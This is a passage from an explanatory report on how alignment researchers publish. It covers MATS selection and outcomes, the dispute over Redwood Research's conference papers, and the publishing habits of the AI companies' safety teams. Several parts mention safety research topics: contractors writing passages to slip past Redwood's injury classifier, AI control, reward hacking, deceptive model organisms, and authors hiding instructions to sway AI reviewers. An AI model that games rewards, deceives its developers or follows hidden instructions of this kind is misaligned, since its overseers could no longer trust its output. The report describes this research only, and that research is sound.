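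With 28 participants, small differences between the readings mean little. Everyone also read them in the same order, so a reaction to one piece could have affected the ratings of later ones. More importantly, the organisers measured approval and did not report whether anyone's view of the risks had changed. One commenter on their post observed that some of the better-liked pieces were less direct about existential risk, and that gentler introductions might attract researchers to topics less relevant to it. An author who wants to persuade this audience therefore faces a trade-off between approval and directness. The ICLR abstract of Ngo's paper, for example, states that future systems might deceive their trainers and seek power, but does not mention catastrophe.

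## The MATS programme and the hiring of new researchers

Unlike Richard Ngo, most people trying to enter alignment research have no secure job, and many have no university place. The training programme MATS now admits more than a hundred of them at a time. It asks its fellows for a research plan and a presentation, but it awards no degree and does not require them to publish, so if they submit papers to conferences, university rules can't be the reason.

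The 2026 classification lists MATS as the leader of 48 safety papers accepted by the conferences, more than any other organisation. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. The ranking favours MATS because the classification counts a training programme as a paper's leader even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. The 48 papers are only 2% of the safety papers that the conferences accepted, so MATS can help to explain why newcomers publish, but it accounts for little of the growth by itself.

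### From application to paper

MATS, whose name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, began in late 2021 as a pilot for people nominated from an introductory course on AI safety. Ryan Kidd, one of about five participants in its first research programme, is now its co-executive director. MATS grew from 63 scholars and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24 to 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors two years later.

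Applications to MATS grew faster than the number of places. The programme accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022, the first round open to anyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7%.

Those 2,203 people first described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad research areas. A language model screened out about a tenth of them. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skill made up half the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The 804 applicants who remained could apply to individual mentors or to groups of mentors with a shared agenda. The mentors invited 519 of them to a test or interview and ranked 189, and MATS made its offers from that list.

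MATS also contacts some applicants' referees, who fill in a form instead of writing a letter. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with Kidd, describes some tangible research output as a requirement in practice. Applicants who want MATS as their first credential therefore often need to have produced some research already.

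The programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, submit a research plan midway and present their work at a closing symposium. A research manager helps them plan and get past obstacles. Mentors from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run a joint group. They pitch projects at the start, give fellows about a week to try some out, and then assign each fellow to one. MATS tells applicants that fellows in this group often get funding to finish their projects afterwards, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

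The ten-week main programme is seldom long enough to finish a paper. Fellows can apply for an extension, now 6 to 12 months long, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. In 2024 the extension lasted four months, and most of those who joined it told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the main programme. The NeurIPS deadline fell on 22 May, in the middle of the extension, and MATS called such deadlines important milestones that shaped what people worked on. Fellows did not have to submit papers, but staff steered them towards doing so, and MATS concluded that it should encourage fellows to aim for publications and that many would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines.

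### How many fellows publish

According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people had taken part in the programme by September 2026 and produced more than 220 papers. About a year earlier, MATS had reported more than 450 participants and 115 papers. The number of papers nearly doubled while the number of participants rose by about 40%, partly because many papers appear a year or more after their authors leave the programme.

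If the 48 conference papers are all among the 220, more than three-quarters of MATS's papers are not counted under its name in the conference figures. Some went to other conferences. Nina Panickssery's paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity came out of the summer 2023 programme and won an award at ACL, the main conference on language processing. Others remained preprints, and the compilers will have credited some to a university or company instead.

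MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks publications of any kind by cohort. Fellows who stayed for the extension published more often than those who left after the main programme.

| Cohort | Left after the main programme: published | Stayed for the extension: published |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
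| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |

Of those who stayed for the extension, 75% had published, compared with 59% of those who left. The extra time probably helped, but MATS chose them partly on the strength of their research plans, so they may have been more likely to publish anyway.

A separate MATS survey in autumn 2025 asked alumni about conferences. Of the 123 who answered, 106 could be matched to recent cohorts. About 68 of the 106 had published something since the programme, and about 35, a third, had a paper at a top conference. Nearly half of those from the earliest of these cohorts, who had had the most time to publish, had a paper at a top conference. Successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true figures are probably lower.

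In 2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of these, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as LessWrong posts. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't measure a shift exactly, but they suggest that a programme which began among forum writers now produces many conference authors. Most of its fellows are newcomers, though, so their papers are poor evidence that existing researchers moved from forums to conferences.

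MATS reports that 75% of its alumni now work in alignment, transparency or security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and MIRI, and some have joined university groups such as CHAI at Berkeley.

### What a paper does that a reference can't

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS gives its fellows credibility because they have passed a demanding selection process, have a senior researcher who can vouch for them, and have a paper with their name on it. He said, "that's what people need to get employed these days".

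A mentor's reference reaches only the employers who ask for it, and it counts most with those who already know the mentor or trust the mentor's judgement. A researcher at Anthropic can phone a colleague about a former fellow, but a recruiter at a company with no ties to the alignment community, or a professor choosing doctoral students in another country, may never have heard of the mentor. Any employer can look up an accepted paper, which at least three or four reviewers with no stake in the fellow's career have judged. The paper can still help ten years later, when the mentor has forgotten the details.

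MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection for its programme more strongly than any other kind of reference. Such references only modestly predicted how highly mentors later rated the person's work, and most of that predictive value disappeared once MATS accounted for other information. These references may therefore have helped applicants partly because selectors trusted people they knew.

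It is hard to predict from an application how well a new researcher will do. In the three cohorts where MATS could check, everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they would do. Employers who receive thousands of applications face the same problem, and a finished paper is closer to the work they are hiring for than a test score. However, while MATS's review of applicants' earlier publications was the best single predictor of whether they would publish again, that is a narrower outcome than how well they do overall.

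Doctoral programmes usually ask for recommendation letters as well as a list of publications. Of the 18 people whom MATS followed up five months after the 2024 extension, 22% were studying for a doctorate. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in summer 2022, co-wrote a paper with his mentor, published another at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and began a doctorate at CHAI before joining Anthropic in 2024. His mentor's good opinion may have helped him as much as either paper.

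Slow conference review also limits how much a paper helps in a first job search. A fellow who leaves MATS at the end of August and submits to the next ICLR gets no decision until the new year. Until then, employers can only read a preprint and ask the mentor about it. NeurIPS suits doctoral applicants better, because its decisions arrive before most American programmes take applications in December.

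### What safety teams ask for

Requirements vary widely between Google DeepMind's safety teams. *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety and Fairness* (undated) asks for a doctorate and a strong record at top machine learning conferences. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), which advertises a post paying up to $365,000, accepts practical experience in place of the doctorate but still requires at least one scientific publication, for example at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (undated), for a less senior job on the same family of models, lists conference papers as a bonus.

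The teams closest to alignment research have lower formal requirements. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus two years of engineering work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) does not list publications as a minimum or preferred qualification. Five advertisements are a small sample, and a junior engineer's job demands less than a senior scientist's. Still, the alignment team does not require its engineers to have conference papers, so papers are not a general entry requirement for alignment work.

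Anthropic goes further in dropping formal qualifications. Its January 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, required no educational credentials, although the company generally asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The advertisement listed experience of writing research papers in machine learning or AI safety as a strength. By June, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) offered $350,000 a year for a similar post. So papers still help candidates for a job that doesn't require a doctorate, and they probably help most when a candidate has no degree. Kidd said that about 20% of MATS's fellows have no bachelor's degree and only 15% have finished a doctorate.

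But a paper is rarely enough to win such a job. MATS reported that 57% of the 2024 extension group had published peer-reviewed work, though in one place it gave this as a share of only those with any publications. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. One person did join such a company, but in a role outside safety. Three of the 18 people MATS followed up had no job. Several in the group had worried about job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering experience, which a paper can't replace. Kidd's explanation is that teams were growing so fast that managers wanted people who could soon lead others.

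Companies can also judge candidates by watching them work instead of depending on papers. Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship, open to people without previous experience, which aims at "a public output (e.g. a paper submission)". More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, and more than 40% received a full-time job offer. Anthropic had four months of evidence about each fellow, so it hardly needed the opinion of conference reviewers. About half of the fellows with papers can't have received an offer, and the papers are more useful to them because they must apply elsewhere.

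### Preprints, forum posts and thinking time

For employers inside the alignment community, a preprint can serve much the same purpose as a conference paper. Kidd spoke of publishing "in a conference" or on arXiv as if either would do, so long as people were talking about the result. Anthropic asked for experience of writing papers without naming any conference. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from the programme had led directly to a job in alignment. But Google DeepMind's more demanding advertisements name the conferences, and a preprint wouldn't meet those requirements.

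Forum posts helped some early fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, who complained to Transformer that conferences are slow, joined MATS in winter 2022–23, published several LessWrong posts on the inner workings of neural networks, and went on to run Apollo Research. But he had also done a doctorate in machine learning. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge a widely read post by someone with no degree and no known mentor.

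Some mentors judge applicants by a test that resembles the research instead of by credentials. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives applicants to his MATS group about ten hours to investigate a question about a model's internals and present what they found. They may use AI. This is fairer than a publication list to people who haven't published, but it takes up the mentor's time, and few employers could run it for every applicant.

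Careers also influence which questions newcomers choose. One MATS mentor complained that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, projects that outsiders can easily judge help the fellows' careers most. The mentor responded by choosing people who would be content to think for the whole programme without producing anything to show. Kidd's description of the job market suggests that this is risky for them. He said many people want to be the "ideas guy", but very few organisations want to hire one, and most of the demand is for researchers who run experiments. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people who received offers from MATS had listed experimental research among their chosen areas.

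The credential and testability explanations are connected. Employers pay for experimental skill because there are now capable models to experiment on, and a paper reporting an experiment is a good way to prove that skill. In 2019 there were few such jobs and even fewer such experiments to run.

### Do established researchers submit less?

If people published only to get hired, they would probably submit fewer papers once they had a secure post. The paper counts can't test this because they don't follow individuals through their careers, but they show a division of labour. People outside Google DeepMind led about 60% of the safety papers its staff worked on. The compilers attribute this to company researchers co-writing and mentoring other people's projects. On such papers, a junior author who needs the credential typically does most of the work and a senior colleague advises.

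Nina Panickssery wrote her award-winning paper as a MATS fellow, joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and has since mentored several groups of newcomers, who need papers as she once did. The need for a credential explains her first paper well, but it explains the later ones less well, since she already has a job at Anthropic. She may want to help her fellows or to see the research done well, and her employer gets a chance to spot people worth hiring. Established researchers who no longer need credentials can thus keep writing conference papers because the people they work with still need them.

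### Is meeting people worth more than the paper?

Some alignment researchers who regularly attend the conferences think most of the value is in meeting people and talking about research. Anyone can register without a paper, so a newcomer who only wanted contacts could skip months of writing and review.

MATS alumni highly value the people they met there. In the 2024 survey, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Some 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, because founders need to know and trust each other, and the programme let them see one another's work before committing.

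The 2025 survey gives more support to the idea that credentials matter. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A paper strengthens a CV, but so do other things, including the MATS name. A mentor's reference is a credential, but it also depends on having met the mentor.

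Contacts probably help more than a paper in getting a first job inside the alignment community, where employers know the mentors and can ask them about a fellow. But the community is small and its jobs are limited. Fellows who look beyond it, or who can't move to Berkeley or London, need evidence, such as a paper, that employers who don't know their mentors will accept. Contacts also tend to lead to papers, because a fellow who meets a collaborator at MATS will often write the next paper with them.

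## Redwood Research and the dispute over conference papers

MATS fellows need papers to get hired by people who don't know them. Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in Berkeley in 2021, was under little of that pressure because its researchers already had jobs and no university set them targets. By March 2023 it had received about $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the money went to Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for people from several AI safety organisations and funders, which left roughly $14 million for Redwood's own work. In its first two years, Redwood had between 6 and 15 researchers at any time, and ML conferences accepted two of its papers.

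### The two papers

"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. Adversarial training means looking for inputs that make a system fail and then training the system on them. Redwood's rule was that a language model continuing a story must never describe anyone getting hurt. A second model, a classifier, blocked continuations it classified as describing an injury. Contractors tried to write passages that the classifier would fail to block, and Redwood retrained it on the ones that succeeded. Contractors then took about twice as long to find a new failure.

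Redwood had hoped to build a system with no failures that anyone could find. In September 2022 its staff wrote that they had fallen well short, and that descriptions of injuries still got through even when they sampled text at random.

Redwood's project differed from most earlier research in two ways. Attackers in earlier studies could usually change an input only by a tiny, mathematically defined amount, while Redwood's contractors could write anything. Redwood also used human judgement, instead of a formula, to decide what counted as a failure. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood on the follow-up work, recalled that Redwood was mostly interested in the unrestricted attacks and had added the human definition somewhat arbitrarily, but the NeurIPS reviewers seemed to prefer the human definition. He wrote that the project was a "success" by academic standards because it got into NeurIPS.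 Redwood could learn little from the acceptance about its own goal. It spent several more months on simpler versions of the problem, made less progress than it wanted, and stopped.

"Interpretability in the Wild", which appeared at ICLR 2023, explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model correctly predicts "Mary". Redwood's team traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and worked out what each group contributes. Steinhardt, by then a Berkeley professor, was a co-author, so at least one author had ordinary academic reasons to publish.

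Redwood considered neither of these its best work. Nate Thomas, its chief executive, rated causal scrubbing substantially above "Interpretability in the Wild". Causal scrubbing is a method for testing whether a proposed explanation of a network's behaviour is right, and Redwood had released it only as Alignment Forum posts. Redwood had run experiments on language models from the start, so its work was testable, but that alone did not lead it to submit its favourite result to a conference.

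Redwood's critics compared it with Sergey Levine's machine learning lab at Berkeley, which was under normal academic pressure and published 30 papers in 2022 on a substantially smaller budget. Levine's lab had a similar or larger number of people, but over half were part-time undergraduates. The critics thought only five of the 30 papers matched Redwood's in quality.

### Does a funder's inside access remove the reason to publish?

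Anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, after showing Redwood a draft. They complained, among other things, that Redwood wrote for effective altruists and rationalists and neglected the wider machine learning community. They had heard that much of its research had never been shared outside the organisation.

One of the critics' explanations was that Redwood had no incentive to publish for the benefit of its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Organisations normally publish partly so that people who don't know them can judge their work, but Open Philanthropy didn't need papers to judge Redwood, because one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board and many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation. The critics also worried that this closeness might stop Open Philanthropy from evaluating Redwood impartially. One reader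 replied that board seats are normal when someone funds an organisation on this scale, and that investors in the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had drawn criticism for not having any.

The timing of the grants supports the critics. Open Philanthropy once commissioned a dozen outside reviews before giving MIRI $500,000. It gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when Redwood had little record beyond its founders' reputation, so papers can't have been a condition of that grant. It gave Redwood another $10 million the next year.

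But inside access doesn't explain everything, since Redwood had that access when it submitted the two papers. The critics mentioned other reasons for not publishing. Much of the research was meant to help Redwood decide what to do next. Some senior staff reportedly thought other alignment organisations' papers contained false claims, and may have feared adding weak papers of their own. Redwood also hoped to influence AI companies through personal contact with their researchers, many of whom it could meet at Constellation. Any of these reasons would keep a group away from conferences even if its funder knew nothing about it.

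In his reply, Thomas agreed that Redwood's research output was too low and said he was eager to raise it. He blamed the problem largely on growing too fast with inexperienced managers. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times, but Redwood grew quickly anyway. Thomas disputed the critics' claim that Redwood had started the adversarial training project without knowing the field, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts first. Another reader pointed out that he did not respond to the complaints about neglecting machine learning researchers and about conflicts of interest.

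In the same discussion, Steinhardt defended Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, whose machine learning background the critics had described as limited. Steinhardt considered him as good as a research scientist at a top university. Some of the critics changed their minds because of this comment. With so little published work to judge by, outsiders had to rely on the opinion of someone who had worked with Redwood.

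### Where Redwood has published since

ICML later accepted a Redwood paper on AI control and selected it for an oral presentation, an honour given to a small share of accepted papers. Redwood Research's home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, prominently features it as the "ICML oral paper" that introduced the subject. Such a credential can help impress visitors even when an organisation does not need it to persuade its funder.

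Most of Redwood's writing appears outside conferences. Redwood Research's *Sitemap* lists 67 entries on its blog for 2025, although a couple only announce podcast appearances. Redwood's staff also post on LessWrong, often with links to the blog or to a preprint. Redwood has also published work jointly with Anthropic, UK AISI and, in August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR.

Redwood introduced control as a subject but writes mainly for its own blog. This helps to explain why *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found so few conference papers on control, although Redwood says that AI companies have built on its work.

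### Krueger's case for making funding conditional

In a 2023 forum post urging alignment researchers to publish, David Krueger was unsure how to classify new organisations like Redwood, and provisionally grouped them with the forum writers outside academia and the large companies.

Krueger answered each reason these researchers gave him for not submitting papers. He argued that those who talked only to their colleagues might be missing strangers with useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were taking the risks more seriously as AI improved. Anyone who couldn't write papers could learn, or hire someone who could. He concluded that being too busy was a matter of incentives, so funders should pay only for work that outsiders could follow. Open Philanthropy had never imposed this condition on MIRI.

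One commenter doubted that the condition would achieve much, because thousands of academics already work under it and a dozen more seemed unlikely to make a difference. Someone replied that those thousands were not paid to study alignment. The first commenter also thought that a funder should be confident that papers are worth more than what the researchers would otherwise do.

Another commenter, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, argued that researchers already have too much incentive to produce signs of progress, which win grants, jobs and status, and too little to make actual progress. A third person objected that researchers should consider what the field gains from a paper, because most of the benefit goes to other people and researchers who weigh only their personal costs and benefits will publish too little.

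The second commenter accepted that test but expected a different answer. In the commenter's view, researchers who care about AI risk and work in computer science departments would always explain alignment to their colleagues and spread good ideas that way, so the others who care about AI risk could concentrate on research. The commenter pointed out that climate modellers do most of their work in technical language with other climate modellers, and nobody thinks they should stop.

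The conference figures give this view some support. Most of the safety papers from 2026 had no link to a known safety organisation or funder, so the subject evidently spread without most forum writers submitting papers. But the figures don't show that the forums' ideas spread too. ChatGPT may have influenced many of those papers more than anything on the Alignment Forum did.

Krueger also suspected, more cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to approach them personally and more skilled competitors are less likely to notice their work and surpass it. Several readers disagreed, saying that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum and that a person who publishes only there risks losing credit to an academic who writes up the same idea. One thought people exaggerate the burden of academic publishing because formatting papers and answering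 reviewers is boring. Krueger replied that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, and that an arrangement can shield people from competition whether or not they intend it to.

### Scrutiny, readers and recruits

The main argument for submitting to conferences is that outsiders notice problems that people within the field miss. Transformer reports that language processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who ignore academic venues and then reinvent existing methods. It also describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, and warns that a close-knit group of researchers who already expect AI to misbehave could read too much into ambiguous results.

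Steinhardt recalled that in its follow-up work on adversarial training, Redwood spent a few weeks stuck on something equivalent to a well-known difficulty. This happened after the NeurIPS paper, so the conference's reviewers had not prevented it. Reviewers see a project once it is finished. An experienced adviser, which the critics also recommended, would have been more useful while the work was under way.

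Outside opinion can also be too discouraging. The critics called the failure of the adversarial training project "wholly unsurprising", since hundreds of researchers had tried to build robust systems for almost a decade with little success. Steinhardt answered that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. He wrote that a randomly chosen machine learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but that he would not have avoided it for that reason. He had received similar warnings about many of his own most successful projects. Outsiders are therefore probably better at spotting errors and repetition than at choosing which problems deserve attention.

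Conference papers may also reach more of the people who build AI. One reader of Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. They typically assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, or said the argument had too little connection to code and mathematics to even be wrong. The critics added that a solution to alignment is useless unless AI developers adopt it, and doubted that Redwood could rely on knowing the right people. Some of OpenAI's own staff had failed to change its course and left to found Anthropic.

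Redwood now advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which weakens this last point a little. Personal contact and publication both seem to have contributed, though it is hard to say how much each did.

A conference paper doesn't guarantee readers either. The commenter who had not published in two years worked partly on neuroscience, and relied on blog posts and direct conversations. Neuroscientists had sometimes said that this commenter might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their peer-reviewed papers closely. The commenter was confident that many more neuroscientists knew the commenter's ideas than would have if they had been published in journals. Another participant replied that few people are so energetic in contacting strangers. The commenter also had a doctorate, and a young researcher without one would struggle to be taken as seriously.

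Conference audiences have become more receptive to alignment research. The LessWrong post *You should go to ML conferences* counts about a third of one year's best papers at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment. Its author guesses that the conferences offer two or three times as much safety work on current kinds of AI as LessWrong does, though with more irrelevant material to sift through.

The critics also thought that papers would help Redwood recruit senior machine learning researchers, who are scarce throughout the alignment field. Redwood had few of them and hired almost entirely from the effective altruism community. It relied on training programmes for beginners, which did work for junior posts. A staff member at the group that later became METR said that Redwood's programmes had been that group's biggest single source of new employees. But programmes for beginners won't attract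 established professors, whereas papers might.

### What a submission costs

The critics estimated that writing up a project takes perhaps 10 to 20% of the time spent on it. For a team of ten, that is one or two people working full-time. The critics put pay for Redwood's junior and mid-level engineers at $150,000 to $250,000, so the write-ups would cost at most $500,000 a year, less than a tenth of the roughly $6.6 million that Redwood spent annually on its own operations. Redwood would have to pay part of this anyway, because new staff need a written account of earlier projects.

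However, this estimate covers only the writing, not the work of satisfying reviewers, and it applies only to people who already know how to write a paper. The commenter who guessed that conference papers would halve some people's useful output also counted the effect of choosing different research to suit the reviewers. The critics' 10 to 20% is plausible for a finished experiment much like other machine learning research, which describes most of Redwood's work in 2023, but the higher guess is more believable for an unfinished theoretical idea.

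Delay is a separate objection. Marius Hobbhahn complained to Transformer in 2025 about the wait for a decision, but that wait matters much less if a preprint is already online. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to be "standing around writing" at all. Posting a preprint doesn't reduce the time spent writing, and neither does writing a forum post with the same care.

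Many researchers also doubt that the reviews are worth waiting for. Reviewing is difficult, unpaid and compulsory, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly pass the job to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get praise from AI reviewers. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that conferences add a track for refuting earlier work, argues that better reviewing is unlikely to solve the problem, because reviewers have too little incentive to do it well and institutions are comfortable with the current system.

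Poor reviewing makes acceptance a weaker sign of quality, but authors can still benefit from preparing a submission. They have to explain the work to people who don't share their assumptions, compare it with earlier methods and state its limits. A mainstream machine learning researcher who replied to Krueger had found academic papers infuriating as a student, but found research on LessWrong harder to follow.

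Academic incentives may do the most harm by affecting which problems people study. Academics complain about colleagues who chase fashionable topics, exaggerate how original a result is, or split one finding across several papers. Safety researchers who learned these habits could lose the freedom to spend a year on something unpromising. But Redwood had that freedom and still changed direction several times in two years, from adversarial training to interpretability and then, by 2023, away from interpretability. The critics thought advice from more senior researchers would have prevented some of these changes, since Redwood could have tested its ideas before hiring people to pursue them. Others might see the changes as a sensible response to disappointing results. Either way, an organisation's research agenda can be unstable without pressure from conferences.

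### How far a preprint goes

The critics mostly asked Redwood to publish preprints. Other researchers can find a preprint through academic searches and cite it, and the format encourages a fuller explanation than a forum post does. The critics also wanted Redwood to submit papers to conferences more often, but conceded that many of the best-known results from OpenAI and Anthropic had never gone through peer review.

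They illustrated this with Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Nanda did the core research independently and described it in a blog post. Steinhardt then helped him turn it into a paper, which the critics found clearly more detailed and rigorous. Nanda agreed that the help with writing up the results was very valuable. The improvement came from rewriting the work for academics, so a preprint would have had most of the same benefit.

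Adam Gleave has observed that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference starts, which suggests that conferences matter less for spreading ideas. If a researcher's standing depends mainly on "how many Twitter likes you get", as Transformer puts it, there is less reason to submit to NeurIPS or ICML. But people who already have followers tend to get more likes, as do results that are easy to summarise. An unknown author with a careful but unexciting paper may do better at a conference, where three reviewers have to read it.

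In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggests a way to separate these functions. He thinks arXiv now spreads new ideas much better than conferences do. He would have a journal review papers quickly, and each conference would then choose the best of the accepted papers, including some a year or two old. Authors would get reviews without depending on a conference's deadline, and conferences would concentrate on highlighting good work and bringing people together.

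Under the current system, an author who publishes only a preprint mainly gives up the reviewers' comments and the credential of an accepted paper. The comments are unreliable, and the credential mattered little to Redwood's staff, who were already well known to the people who paid them.

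## Publishing by the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic need conference papers as a credential about as little as Redwood's staff did, because they already have well-paid jobs. They may still have submitted papers to conferences because the machine learning researchers around them did. The three companies hire from the same pool and researchers move between them, but the companies release their safety work in quite different ways.

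### Papers with company authors and papers led by companies

In the 2026 classification of conference papers, 107 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 have at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 have one from OpenAI and 51 have one from Anthropic. The three companies therefore contributed to at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about a tenth, and probably to fewer, because some papers probably have authors from two of them.

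The compilers credited Google DeepMind with leading 42 of its 107 papers. Only MATS and Mila led more, so OpenAI and Anthropic led at most 42 each. Other organisations therefore led at least 32 of OpenAI's 74 papers and at least nine of Anthropic's 51.

Part of the gap comes from how the compilers counted. They credited a company with a paper only if its own authors led the work, so one DeepMind researcher among several university authors was not enough. They were more generous to other organisations, including MATS, and credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or supervised. The compilers say that the shares of Google DeepMind and Anthropic would rise significantly if they counted the companies' secondary authors in the same way.

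The rest of the gap comes from how company researchers work with outsiders. For example, a Google DeepMind researcher might mentor a MATS fellow, who runs the experiments on a model that anyone can download and submits the paper to ICLR. The paper would be one of Google DeepMind's 107, but MATS would lead it. It would be a conference paper mainly because the fellow needs one, so it is weak evidence of a publishing habit at Google DeepMind. It would also contain nothing about the company's own models, which probably makes it easier for the mentor to get permission to be listed as an author.

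### What the companies published from 2022 to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic released between January 2022 and July 2024. The three researchers, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, went through the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the category it fitted best.

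| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Enhancing human feedback means finding better ways to train a model on people's judgements, including in cases that people find hard to judge. This topic and interpretability together make up 50 of the 80 papers. This fits the prediction that company norms would produce papers on methods close to the companies' own models, since training on human feedback makes a chatbot pleasant to use. But it doesn't distinguish the companies from anyone else, because interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight account for 55% of safety papers at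 the three conferences, where most authors work elsewhere.

The list is incomplete. It leaves out papers with an outside first author and papers whose titles lacked the right keywords, unless a company's own website linked to them. One reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that the search had missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues attributed 12 interpretability papers to Anthropic but gave the category's total as 17 in one passage and 19 elsewhere. The figure of 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which excluded some papers because of a fault in their code.

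Delaney and colleagues also considered why a company might keep safety research to itself. A method that makes a model both safer and more capable could help competitors. Attackers could learn from robustness research what they have to overcome. Sometimes a company doesn't publish simply because nobody wants to write a paper. Interpretability research is easier to release, and good work on it impresses the technical people companies want to hire.

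Companies have reasons not to publish work on model organisms, since a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public, encourage regulation and increase the company's liability if its products later failed in a similar way. Yet Anthropic researchers pioneered this work. Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue it despite the usual incentives, and suggested that its many interpretability papers might also reflect its values and history more than commercial pressure.

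### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Of the three labs' safety teams, Google DeepMind's stays closest to ordinary academic practice. Its researchers write papers and use their alignment blog on Medium mostly to share them as they come out. They post rougher results, such as interpretability progress reports, directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

A member of the team explained this in the comments under Bashkansky (2025), *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a LessWrong post by an OpenAI researcher. The commenter saw little benefit to readers in a separate company website. They thought it would mainly attach the company's brand to the research, which helps the company's reputation and can bring a piece more readers whether or not it deserves them. This seemed to them a poor idea for informal work.

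Google DeepMind's researchers have kept posting on the LessWrong forum while publishing conference papers, and some projects come out in several forms. MONA, for example, is a paper on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend. The team also wrote a Medium post for machine learning researchers with some interest in safety and a LessWrong post for people heavily involved in the subject.

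OpenAI's publishing habits have changed more. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a NeurIPS paper on training AI systems from people's comparisons of their behaviour, a safety technique that later became a standard part of making chatbots. OpenAI's 2018 proposal for aligning AI through debate appeared as a preprint. In 2020 and 2021, several of its staff published studies of image-recognition networks in Distill, an online journal. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in the older model GPT-2 do, and published the paper on its own website.

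In August 2022, OpenAI committed in *Our approach to alignment research* to sharing its alignment work openly "when it's safe to do so". It said it wanted every developer of AGI to use the best alignment techniques. A preprint or a web page would serve to persuade other developers as well as a conference would.

OpenAI opened a separate blog for alignment research on 1 December 2025, with an introduction and two technical posts. Bashkansky had joined the alignment team that January and found more safety research inside the company than she expected. Much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers were not on LessWrong. The introductory post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for work that is too early, too narrow or changing too quickly for a full paper.

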